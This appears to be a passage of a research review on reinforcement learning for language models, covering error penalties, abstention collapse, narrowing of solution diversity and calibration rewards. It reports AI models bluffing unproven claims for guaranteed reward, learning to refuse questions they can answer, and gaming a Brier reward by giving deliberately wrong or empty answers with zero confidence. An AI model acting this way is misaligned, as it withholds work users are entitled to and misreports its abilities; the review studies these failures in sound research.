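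In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that ask whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. When the goal doesn't follow, the model can claim without proof that it does and receive a guaranteed reward, b. It can instead try to show that the goal doesn't follow, which earns r if a checker accepts the demonstration and nothing otherwise.

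The guaranteed reward here goes to a bluff, but abstention plays the same role under a rule that penalizes errors. Adding λ to every score changes a correct answer from +1 to 1 + λ, an abstention from 0 to λ, and an error from −λ to 0. The differences between scores stay the same, so abstaining in effect earns a guaranteed reward of λ.

In one comparison, the average reward for an attempt was 95% of the guaranteed reward when training began. All four runs moved toward bluffing at first and then recovered, ending with the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the puzzles. In four matching runs, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate, so getting better did not increase the reward. All four of these runs collapsed into bluffing. Both sets of runs had the same average rewards at the start, so the difference came from improvement during training.

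Only runs that started close to break-even recovered as the model improved. On harder puzzles, where attempts earned on average 92% of the reward for abstaining, none of three runs recovered within 160 steps. A novel idea usually starts with a much lower average reward. Under λ = 1, an idea with a 5% chance of success averages 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 points on the shifted scale, a tenth of the reward for abstaining.

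Models stayed more honest when training started leniently. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained the model with generous rewards for attempts, then cut those rewards to the 92% level, and it stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. Models trained at that level throughout were at most 47% honest. The lenient start resembles the contract that worked in the lemonade experiment, which had little penalty for failure early and strict rewards later.

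They also tested abstention, using a smaller model that solved 70% of a set of grade-school math problems before reinforcement learning. The model kept answering most problems when the average reward for answering was higher than the reward for "I don't know". When the reward for abstaining was high enough, it abstained on at least four problems in five.

### How the choice to answer shuts down

A model that abstains on problems it would probably get wrong is following the rule. The more serious charge is that penalties can also make it abstain on problems it would probably get right. Che and colleagues explain how this can happen, starting with the model's decision whether to answer.

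Let a be the probability that the model answers a question. Training adjusts the log-odds of answering, v = ln(a/(1 − a)). The model answers 88% of the time when v = 2, 50% when v = 0, and 0.01% when v = −9.2.

Let m be the average reward for answering, (1 + λ)q − λ. Since abstaining earns nothing, the question's expected reward is a × m. Its slope, which tells the algorithm how strongly to adjust v, is

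a(1 − a) × m.

The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the gate is half open and about 0.0001 when the model answers one time in 10,000. When the gate is almost shut, even training on a question the model should answer opens it only very slightly.

The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this kind of drift. If v₀ is the starting value of v, the pull back toward it is

β × a(1 − a) × (v − v₀),

which contains the same vanishing factor. For a model that starts out answering 88% of the time, the pull has a strength of 0.5β when the gate is half open. By the time the model answers one question in 10,000, it has moved much further from its starting point, but the pull has shrunk to about 0.001β. The reward signal and the KL penalty fade out together.

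The total KL penalty for never answering is also small. For this model, never answering diverges from its starting behavior by only about 2.1, so with β = 0.01 the penalty is about 0.02 points per question. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would fix this, because the penalty would then grow without limit as the model approached never answering, but standard RLHF does not do that. A bonus for keeping the model's choices random does not help, because its effect fades in the same way. Training methods that omit the KL penalty lack even this weak pull back toward the starting behavior.

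So far this shows that a closed gate is hard to reopen, but not why it would close on easy questions. Che and colleagues prove that if every question had its own gate, training would open the gates on questions worth answering and close the others, apart from borderline cases. But a language model uses much of the same machinery to decide whether to answer any question, so updates on one question affect whether it answers the others.

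In the main simulation, the model gets the easy half of the questions right 90% of the time and the hard half right 20% of the time. With λ = 4.5, answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The hard questions therefore push the shared gate closed about seven and a half times as strongly as the easy ones push it open.

### Rising reward and falling coverage

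While this happens, the training curve looks good. Let L be the average number of points the model loses per question. Once the gate is nearly shut, L is proportional to a, and v falls at a rate roughly equal to L. Since a shrinks by about the same proportion for each unit that v falls, L declines at a rate of about L². The solution is

L ≈ 1/(t + 1/L₀),

where t is training time and L₀ is the loss at the start. A loss of 1 point shrinks to 0.1 after 9 units of time and to 0.01 after 99. The full proof allows for some slowly changing factors, but mean reward still climbs toward zero roughly in proportion to 1/t. A developer watching only that curve would see steady improvement, while coverage was falling toward nothing.

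In the version of the simulation where models can best tell which questions they can answer, the model trained with the penalty answered no questions and scored zero. The best policy for that version answers 46.9% of the questions and averages about 0.2 points.

Che and colleagues used a simulation to test whether the model could get better at the hard questions before it stopped answering them. Average accuracy needed to rise by 27 percentage points before answering everything would break even. By the end of the collapse it had risen by half a point, because the model rarely answered and so got very little practice.

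In theory the shutdown is temporary, because the model still answers occasionally and slowly learns to favor the questions where answering earns reward. But the time this takes grows exponentially with how strongly the model must learn to favor them, so it may far exceed any realistic training budget.

### What normalization does to the penalty

GRPO computes each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This normalization can substantially change the penalty or cancel it.

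In a group with no abstentions, where a fraction f of the answers are right and each wrong answer incurs a penalty λ, the average reward is f − λ(1 − f). A right answer scores (1 + λ)(1 − f) above this average, and a wrong one scores (1 + λ)f below it. Dividing by the standard deviation, (1 + λ)√(f(1 − f)), cancels the factor 1 + λ and leaves an advantage of √((1 − f)/f) for a right answer and −√(f/(1 − f)) for a wrong one. A penalty of 9 therefore has the same effect as no penalty when every rollout is either right or wrong.

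If only one rollout in a group of G answers and the rest abstain, an answer that earns r gives the group an average reward of r/G and a standard deviation of |r|√(G − 1)/G. The answer's advantage is therefore √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the size of r. An error then counts as much as a success, so the effective penalty is 1 and the effective threshold is 50%.

Here are the advantages in groups of 16 rollouts:

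| Group | λ | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 12 wrong | 1 or 9 | +1.73 | −0.58 | none in group |
| 4 right, 4 wrong, 8 abstain | 1 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| 4 right, 4 wrong, 8 abstain | 9 | +0.74 | −1.72 | +0.49 |
| 1 right, 15 abstain | 1 or 9 | +3.87 | none in group | −0.26 |
| 1 wrong, 15 abstain | 1 or 9 | none in group | −3.87 | +0.26 |

The value of λ matters only in the mixed group, where raising it from 1 to 9 makes training favor abstention. So if the model attempts the problem in every rollout and normalization is on, a penalty cannot shift it from novel approaches to routine ones. The penalty can only affect whether the model answers, and only if the group includes some abstentions.

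Che and colleagues point out the opposite danger, that a model may answer when it should abstain. With λ = 4.5, the model should answer only when it has at least an 82% chance of being right. But once answers become rare, normalized training encourages any answer that is more likely to be right than wrong. On a question with a 70% chance of success, training therefore discourages answers while they are common and encourages them once they are rare. The model ends up answering in roughly one rollout per group, so its abstention rate depends on the group size rather than on λ.

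The same arithmetic undermines the advice to use a low penalty where exploration matters. Suppose a developer sets the penalty λ to 0.04 so that an idea with a 5% chance of success is just worth proposing. If the model rarely proposes anything, a group will usually contain at most one attempt, and a lone failed attempt counts as heavily as it would at λ = 1. Only a penalty of zero avoids this, because a group with one failure and 15 abstentions then has identical rewards and produces no update.

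Discarding groups whose rewards are all the same and sampling replacements doesn't prevent the collapse. Each training step becomes more effective but needs more rollouts, and Che and colleagues prove that the reward's average effect per rollout doesn't change.

### The collapse in language models

Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on short factual questions with λ = 4.5. Four fifths of the questions were hard for the model, with an estimated accuracy between 15% and 35%. It was at least 90% accurate on the rest. The first word of each response had to signal either an answer or a refusal, so the researchers could directly read the model's probability of answering. They subtracted the average reward but did not divide by the standard deviation, which rules out standard-deviation normalization as the cause of their results.

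The researchers tracked 500 easy questions that they had kept out of training. Within ten steps, the median probability that the model would answer one fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. The model still had the knowledge, because when they forced it to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time.

Three control runs showed that penalties on questions the model couldn't answer had made it stop answering easy ones. These runs used the same questions and the same random choices but removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median probability of answering the easy ones stayed at 1.000 throughout in all three. At the end of the penalized runs, the gradient from the reward measured exactly zero on a fixed batch of questions, and the gradient from the KL penalty was below a billionth. In the control, the reward gradient was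 108.

Bottman and Oblomkov saw a related spillover when they trained models to judge computer programs. Updates on correct programs also made the models more likely to call buggy programs correct. Near break-even, the share of buggy programs that the models caught fell almost to zero before recovering. The one run that left out the correct programs did not have this drop.

The larger Qwen2.5-7B behaved differently in the long run. It started out more cautious, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when it was allowed to refuse. Its chance of answering collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943, and its median chance of answering ended at 1.0. The average was only 0.65, so it was still refusing many questions it could have answered. In the control run, the median rose to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.0.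 There was only one penalized run at this size, so it shows that late recovery can happen but is weak evidence of when to expect it.

These experiments are strong evidence that the mechanism exists, but weaker evidence about how often it occurs in practice. Both models come from one family, the questions are trivia, and the researchers chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points. They did not test refusals written in the model's own words, or several features of commercial training systems. The proofs do not cover the ordinary case of a single network that produces both answers and refusals, although both models in the experiments are of this kind.

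### When to expect it

According to Che and colleagues, the collapse requires three things together:

- Answering every question loses points on average, which means that average accuracy is below the answer threshold.
- The questions share the machinery that decides whether to answer, and that machinery has a limited range, so it can't easily separate good bets from bad ones.
- Abstaining is an action that the model chooses during training.

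In the class of models analyzed, removing any one of these prevents the collapse. The proposed fix is to remove the option to abstain during training.

Che and colleagues use the same conditions to explain why other penalized training has worked. *TruthRL* and the similar method TIAR both reduced false answers without runaway refusal. Both set λ = 1, the only value that normalization doesn't change, and their training data was probably easy enough, or came with enough supporting documents, that answering everything gained points on average. They also warn that where answering everything loses points, a rising mean reward can be a sign of collapse into refusal.

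The logic-puzzle results of Mohamadi and colleagues fit this account fairly well. Without a penalty, the model was 84% accurate. That is above the answer threshold for λ = 5 (83%) but below the thresholds for λ = 10 (91%), where training nearly failed, and λ = 20 (95%), where it failed. Their MATH results are a counterexample. The model was 88% accurate without a penalty, which is also below the threshold for λ = 10, yet it still answered about two thirds of the problems with that penalty, so losing points on average makes a collapse possible but not certain.

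This situation is common on hard questions. Nearly all the frontier models in the first AA-Omniscience results, which used λ = 1, scored below zero. If those models abstain whenever their confidence is below some fixed level, training them on such questions with that penalty would at first push them toward abstaining. The ratio of right to wrong answers also differed between models, so a penalty that avoided this effect in one would cause it in another.

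On research problems, even a tiny penalty for failure almost always makes proposing a long shot a losing choice on average. The spillover to other problems matters as much as that loss, because a model trained mostly on problems where its ideas fail could learn to withhold ideas on problems where they would have worked. No one has tested this on open-ended research. In the trivia experiments, models kept the skill after they stopped answering, so a developer who noticed them answering fewer questions could still recover it. Recovery would be harder if a model stopped trying before it had learned the skill.

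Some developers already train in stages to avoid the problem. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a method for reducing false answers, first lets the model explore what it knows, then teaches it when to abstain in a separate stage, to prevent "premature policy collapse". It also uses the model's current rollouts to estimate which questions the model can answer, so a question can move from "should abstain" to "should answer" during training. Like the generous start that Bottman and Oblomkov tested, training in stages gives the model time to succeed more often before errors are penalized heavily. The approach doesn't help with problems that the model never solves in the first stage, because however long that stage lasts, attempts at them still earn a negative average reward once the penalty is introduced.

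## The case that training on average reward narrows the search

Ordinary RLVR gives a model no reason to abstain, but models trained this way still tend to settle on a few familiar approaches. Some researchers attribute this to maximizing average reward. The average depends only on how often a model is right, so a model that always solves a problem the same way scores as well as one that solves it equally often in five different ways.

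The narrowing predates RLVR. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that RLHF reduces the variety of a model's outputs. On a hard problem, less variety can mean that the model never tries the approach that works.

### How one correct method takes over

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, show that nothing in the usual RLVR objective prevents this. Suppose a problem has m correct solutions, and the model produces solution y with probability π(y). If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is

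J = π(y₁) + π(y₂) + … + π(yₘ).

J can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 whenever all the model's probability is on correct solutions. Every such distribution is therefore optimal, which is their theorem. Always giving y₁ is as good as choosing evenly among all m solutions, so once every answer the model gives is correct, the reward doesn't push it toward either.

The model's final distribution therefore depends on the training process. Suppose the model solves a problem by algebra in 30% of its attempts and by geometry in 20%, and gets the other 50% wrong. In a group of 16 rollouts, algebra succeeds 4.8 times on average and geometry 3.2 times. Each correct rollout has the same advantage, so algebra gets 1.5 times as much total reinforcement as geometry. Algebra is then more common in the next group, and its lead grows again. If every update equals its average, algebra's share of the correct answers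 rises from 60% to about 83% by the time the model solves the problem 99% of the time.

Lochab and colleagues prove that each update changes the logarithm of the ratio between two correct methods' probabilities by an average of

η × K × a × (p₁ − p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities, K is the number of rollouts, a is the advantage of a correct rollout, and η is the learning rate. The more common method always gains on average, and for a given advantage it gains faster as the gap widens.

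Two methods that are equally likely at first don't stay equally likely. Eight correct rollouts split evenly between them only 27% of the time, and the next update favors whichever method produced more of them. In a simulation with three equally likely correct outputs, GRPO concentrated on one of them at random.

Unusual methods are at the greatest disadvantage. A method with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups of 16 rollouts, and one with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 2%. When a method is absent from a group, it gets no reinforcement, and its probability shrinks as the probabilities of other methods grow.

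The proof treats each method as a separate option with its own adjustable score, which is much simpler than a real language model, so Lochab and colleagues also tested the idea on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They kept the total reinforcement for correct rollouts the same but gave a larger share to the rarer ones. Averaged over five math benchmarks, pass@64 was 3.5 to 4.8 points higher than with GRPO. Pass@1 was about the same for two of the models and 2 points lower for the third. Since only the division of reinforcement among correct answers had changed, this is good evidence that rewarding every correct answer equally is one cause of the narrowing.

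### Does training reach beyond the base model?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve before the training, but doesn't enable it to solve new ones.

They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. On math benchmarks, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts.

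Training can raise a model's average score while making it less likely to solve hard problems. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem in 50% of attempts and a hard one in 2%, while the trained model solves the easy one in 90% and the hard one in 0.01%. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 26%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both, but the trained model has only a 2.5% chance of solving the hard one.

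Given enough attempts, a model might reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model had solved each of 25 grade-school problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came from sound reasoning. They also found that the base model could already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did extend the range of problems a model could solve. Their paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and much later research responds to it.

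### Overtraining on solved problems

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) agree that pass@k falls at large k. But they argue that training does add new abilities, and that excessive practice on solved problems hides the gain.

If a model solves a problem in one of 8 rollouts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it still concentrates the model's attempts on whichever solutions are already common.

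One experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 passes. The share of training problems solved in at least 7 of 8 rollouts rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, the model's average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training after the fifth pass therefore reduced the model's breadth, with almost no gain in reliability.

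Yuan and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model learned to solve some of them but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total number it could solve fell. A falling total therefore doesn't rule out new abilities. The result is weaker evidence that the base model could not have solved the new problems, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

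The paper's most informative experiment restricted training to problems of a given difficulty. Training only on problems where all 8 rollouts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it. Standard GRPO gets no signal when every rollout fails, so it doesn't make the updates that widened the search here.

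Yuan and colleagues turned this into a method that gives nearly all the weight to problems with few or no successes. It raised pass@1 on four benchmarks by between 2.5 and 12.7 points. On AIME 2025, a benchmark of 30 competition problems, pass@256 rose from 53.3% for the base model to 63.3%, or three more problems. On the other three benchmarks it rose by less than half a point, so most of the benefit came from keeping what the base model could already do.

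### Losing the rarely solved problems

In the workshop paper *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) locates the damage in problems that the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. The base model usually fails these problems on one try but has a good chance of solving them at least once in 256 tries.

If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 8 rollouts in a group will fail 92% of the time, and the group will provide no training signal. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes parameters that the model uses for every problem. As a result, the model can stop producing the rare correct approach before it has been rewarded often enough to reinforce it. Similarly, penalties on hard questions can make a model stop answering easy ones.

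Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO three times on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to an average of 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. On a separate diagnostic set, pass@256 for the rarely solved problems fell by 39 points.

Zhou then trained the model with the usual reward only on problems the base model had solved at least once in 8 tries. On other problems, a KL penalty kept the model close to its original behavior. Pass@1 rose further, to 29.0%, pass@256 reached 73.0%, and the decline on rarely solved problems disappeared.

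The size of the loss is uncertain because the paper's counts conflict. Zhou reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 rarely solved problems, but only 201 problems of all kinds. The comparison between the two training methods is stronger evidence because the improvement appeared in all three runs.

Zhou's lesson for training is nearly the opposite of the one Yuan and colleagues draw. Zhou keeps practicing problems the model can solve and protects the rest from change, while Yuan and colleagues mostly stop practicing solved problems and penalize errors on the rest. Both approaches prevented most or all of the loss, which suggests that the damage comes from how practice on one problem affects others and that RLVR can avoid it. Neither result shows that a model can find a kind of solution it had no chance of producing before. Zhou says the protective method does not do this, and it found almost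 no new solutions to problems beyond the base model's reach.

### Counting distinct solutions

Pass@k measures breadth only indirectly, because it rises whenever a model becomes more accurate, even if every correct answer uses the same method. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) measures breadth directly with a benchmark called ModeBench. Its tasks have several correct solutions, and the verifier identifies which one the model found. In one task, the model colors the points of a network, and each valid coloring is a different solution.

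Their main measure is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. If solution c makes up a fraction q_c of the correct answers, this chance is

1 − Σ q_c².

In the example with algebra and geometry, it falls from 0.48 to about 0.28 while the model's accuracy nearly doubles.

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on five kinds of task with three reinforcement learning methods. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The model had initially solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way, but after training with one of the methods the number fell to as low as 22.

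They also sampled answers from seven leading commercial and open models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. These models answered about 99% of the questions correctly, but two correct answers to the same question differed only 23% of the time. The figure for the most diverse small model was 57%, though it answered just 27% of the questions. On the coloring problems, eight correct attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol produced an average of 1.16 different colorings. About 500 attempts at each Python problem produced only one to four of its several hundred solutions.

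The figures show that a model can be excellent at finding an answer and still explore very little. They don't show that RLVR caused this in the leading models, because d'Aliberti and colleagues had no earlier versions of those models for comparison. Repetition does no harm to someone who needs only one valid coloring, but it matters when the usual answer stops working, for instance because one of the colors is no longer available.

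Their remedy is to save one verified example of each solution the model finds and train it on all the saved solutions equally often. This improved both accuracy and diversity across three model sizes, and the models were more likely to have a valid alternative when an option was removed from the task. Other methods, including the one from Lochab and colleagues, helped on some tasks but not consistently. Training on saved solutions can't help with a solution the model has never found, and a different coloring is much less novel than an original idea.

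*Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) gives extra credit for surprising steps within a correct answer. A step counts as surprising if a copy of the model that has seen a correct solution would have been less likely to take it. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, pass@16 on the 2024 AIME problems was 63.3%, compared with 40.0% under GRPO. The method also did better on most of the other tests, so rewarding correctness need not narrow the search if surprising steps receive more of the reward.

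### Penalties that widen the search

In several experiments, penalties for wrong answers made models search less cautiously, though rewards for right answers may narrow their search.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) splits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) into learning from a model's correct answers, scored +1, and learning from its wrong ones, scored −1. Using 7,500 competition problems, the researchers trained some versions of two small Qwen models only on correct answers and others only on wrong ones.

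Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for its correct answers improved pass@1, but with more than 8 attempts per problem it did worse than the base model. Penalizing only its wrong answers improved pass@k at nearly every k, and at 256 attempts the model outperformed versions trained with standard methods. Qwen3-4B, also trained only with penalties for wrong answers, reached a pass@1 of 94.0% on the same kind of problem, compared with 93.9% for GRPO.

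The explanation lies in where the probability goes. When training rewards one choice, it lowers the scores of all the others, including other correct ones. When training penalizes a choice, it raises the scores of all the others in proportion to how likely they already were. Zhu and colleagues derive this for individual words or word pieces, but the arithmetic is the same for whole methods. Applying their formula once to the earlier example, with a step size of 1, gives:

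| | Algebra (correct) | Geometry (correct) | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| After rewarding one algebra solution | 37% | 19% | 44% |
| After penalizing one wrong answer | 36% | 23% | 41% |

Both updates make the model more accurate, but the reward makes geometry rarer and the penalty makes it more common. Penalties also stop once the model no longer makes errors, so they don't keep reinforcing a method that already works.

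Zhu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training refines what a model already knows and doesn't introduce new behavior. An approach that starts with almost no probability will still have almost none after a few penalties, so the method is better at helping a model keep its unusual ideas than at helping it form new ones.

They also propose a compromise that keeps both kinds of update but gives wrong answers more weight. When Yuan and colleagues tested it on a benchmark of olympiad problems, pass@256 was 74.6%, compared with 68.7% when right and wrong answers had equal weight. The base model scored 78.5%, so the extra weight on wrong answers prevented more than half of the drop.

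### Which errors to penalize most

Standard GRPO penalizes all the wrong answers in a group equally. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the worst wrong answers are those that training has made more likely, because they take up probability that could go to other approaches. As standard GRPO training went on, a substantial fraction of the wrong answers became much more likely than they had been under the original model. One plausible reason is that they share many steps with answers that earned rewards.

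Their Asymmetric Confidence-aware Error Penalty (ACE) compares the probability of each wrong answer with its probability under the original model. The logarithm of that ratio is c, and ACE multiplies the usual penalty by

1 + α ln(1 + eᶜ),

with α set to 1 in the main experiments. An error that has become about seven times as likely (c = 2) gets 3.13 times the usual penalty. One whose probability hasn't changed (c = 0) gets 1.69 times, and one that is only a twentieth as likely as before (c = −3) gets 1.05 times. The penalty therefore falls most heavily on mistakes that are turning into habits and least on those the model is already abandoning. In practice, Xu and colleagues divide c by the length of the answer, which brings the multipliers closer together.

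They trained three models on about 17,000 math problems. Here are the pass@32 results on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

| Model | Base model | GRPO | GRPO with ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 93.5% | 91.3% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 90.6% | 88.6% | 91.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.8% | 79.3% | 81.5% |

Pass@1 rose by about a point or less in each case. With ACE, the two Qwen models regained more breadth than they had lost with GRPO, but the Llama model remained 3.3 points below its starting level.

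Some of this gain may come from penalizing errors more heavily in general, since even an error whose probability hasn't changed gets a penalty 69% larger than usual. Xu and colleagues also tested a version that added a penalty only for errors that had become more likely. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it reached 93.1%, compared with 91.3% for GRPO and 94.3% for the full method. Targeting those errors therefore seems to account for a good part of the improvement.

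*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) also treats some errors as more useful than others. It cites a finding that near misses teach a model much more than random wrong answers, and it proposes training a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

### What an option to abstain changes

These penalties differ from the error penalty λ, which makes wrong answers score worse than abstaining. In the experiments by Zhu, Yuan and Xu and their colleagues, "I don't know" would fail the check like any other wrong answer, so a model could avoid the penalty only by solving the problem.

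The extra weight on errors also leaves the goal of training unchanged, because a model that is always right does best whatever the weight. The weight affects only how training reaches that goal. Raising λ does change the goal, because abstaining becomes the best choice on more questions. When every rollout is either right or wrong, GRPO's normalization cancels λ. ACE avoids this by changing the penalties after normalization.

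Suppose a model tries a standard approach to a problem 60% of the time and a less common one 29% of the time, and both fail. It tries a third approach, the only one that works, 1% of the time and abstains the remaining 10%. Failures are penalized, while abstaining scores 0. Penalizing the standard approach pushes abstention up ten times as hard as the third approach, because abstention is ten times as likely to begin with. Penalizing the less common approach pushes abstention up further. Abstention can become the most common response before the model has tried the third approach often enough to earn a reward.

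When a model cannot abstain, lowering the probability of a failed approach can only raise the probability of other attempts. This is why Yuan and colleagues could widen a model's search by penalizing every rollout on problems it had failed to solve. If abstaining had scored 0, the same penalties would have pushed the model toward abstaining, much as the trivia models trained by Che and colleagues stopped answering.

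## The case for training confidence separately from the answer

Taking away the option to abstain keeps a model trying, but people still need to know which of its answers to trust. The model can answer every question and also report how likely each answer is to be right. Whoever deploys the model can then exercise caution by deciding how much confidence an answer needs before anyone acts on it.

A model trained with an error penalty of λ = 3 learns to withhold an idea that has a 5% chance of working. If its confidence were trained separately from the answer, it would propose the idea and report 5% confidence. The same model could then serve both a mathematician with a fast proof checker, who might look at every idea above 1%, and a hospital, which might discard anything below 99%.

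### Rewarding the answer and the confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, answers it, discusses what might be wrong with the answer and states a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

Y − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the usual correctness reward, and the second is the Brier score without its constant.

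If an answer has a chance q of being right and the model honestly reports c = q, the Brier term subtracts q(1 − q) on average. The total reward therefore averages q − q(1 − q) = q². This rises with q, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance. An idea with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.0025 points on average, slightly better than giving up with a deliberately wrong answer and a confidence of 0, which scores 0.

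The confidence term adds no obstacle to a novel idea, but the correctness term still favors the routine one. In the earlier choice between a routine answer with a 90% chance of being right and a novel one with a 5% chance, the routine answer averages 0.81 points under this reward. If a novel success earned V points instead of 1, the novel answer would average 0.05V − 0.0475, so V would have to exceed about 17 for the novel answer to score higher. This threshold was 18 with no error penalty and 69 with λ = 3.

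### Accuracy and calibration

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the essential paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had incomplete evidence. In separate runs, they trained the model on 15,000 math problems. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy among answers with similar confidence.

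| Subject | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Ordinary RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Math | Ordinary RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Math | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 |

After ordinary RLVR, the model gave almost every HotpotQA answer a confidence above 90%. Training its confidence as well taught it to report uncertainty, with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy.

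The improvement partly carried over to new subjects. On six other datasets, the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary RLVR and 0.40 before any reinforcement learning. An average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still too large for anyone who needs to tell an idea with a 5% chance of working from one with a 20% chance.

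Developers can separate the two kinds of training further. In one variant, Damani and colleagues started from a model that had already gone through RLVR and applied the Brier reward only to the part of each response that assessed confidence. This model's accuracy was 62.0% and its calibration error was 0.08. They also trained a second model to judge the first one's answers. On math, this judge matched RLCR's calibration error and gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 67% for RLCR. Running two large models is expensive, but training a separate judge can't make the first model less willing to propose novel solutions, because it leaves that model unchanged.

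### Getting hard questions wrong on purpose

A model trained only on the Brier score, 1 − (Y − c)², can improve its score by giving a deliberately wrong answer. If it has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, an honest attempt with a reported confidence of 0.2 averages 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.84 points. If it writes nonsense and reports a confidence of 0, it scores a perfect 1.

Che and colleagues show how a correctness reward prevents this. If a right answer earns an extra α points, the average reward is

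1 − c² + q(α − 1 + 2c),

so the reward changes by α − 1 + 2c for each unit of increase in q. With no correctness reward (α = 0), this is negative whenever the stated confidence is below 50%. The model then gains by becoming less accurate on its hardest questions and lowering its confidence to match. With α = 1, the weight in RLCR, the expression is 2c, which is positive unless confidence is zero. A model that reports zero confidence gains nothing from a small improvement in accuracy, so it could get stuck there. Any α above 1 rewards greater accuracy at every level of confidence.

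The weight also matters for long shots. If a model reports a confidence of 5%, a right answer scores only 0.1 points more than a wrong one when α = 1, compared with 1 point more under ordinary RLVR. With α = 2, the difference is 1.1 points. RLCR therefore gives a rare success about a tenth of the usual reinforcement. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel this effect if the model reported the same confidence every time, but Damani and colleagues left that step out.)

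Models have exploited this flaw in experiments. When Damani and colleagues trained a model using only the Brier score, applied to the whole response, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but never correct.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that a model can gain by failing on purpose even with a correctness reward, if the confidence term is too large. They multiplied the Brier term by k, with the correctness reward fixed at 1, and proved that the combination is safe only when k is at most 1, which agrees with the condition on α. With k = 2, an honest attempt averages q(2q − 1) points. That is negative when q is below 50%, so the model scores better by deliberately failing questions it would probably get wrong.

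Here is the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training on a version of HotpotQA with some of the text removed:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier term with k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier term with k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

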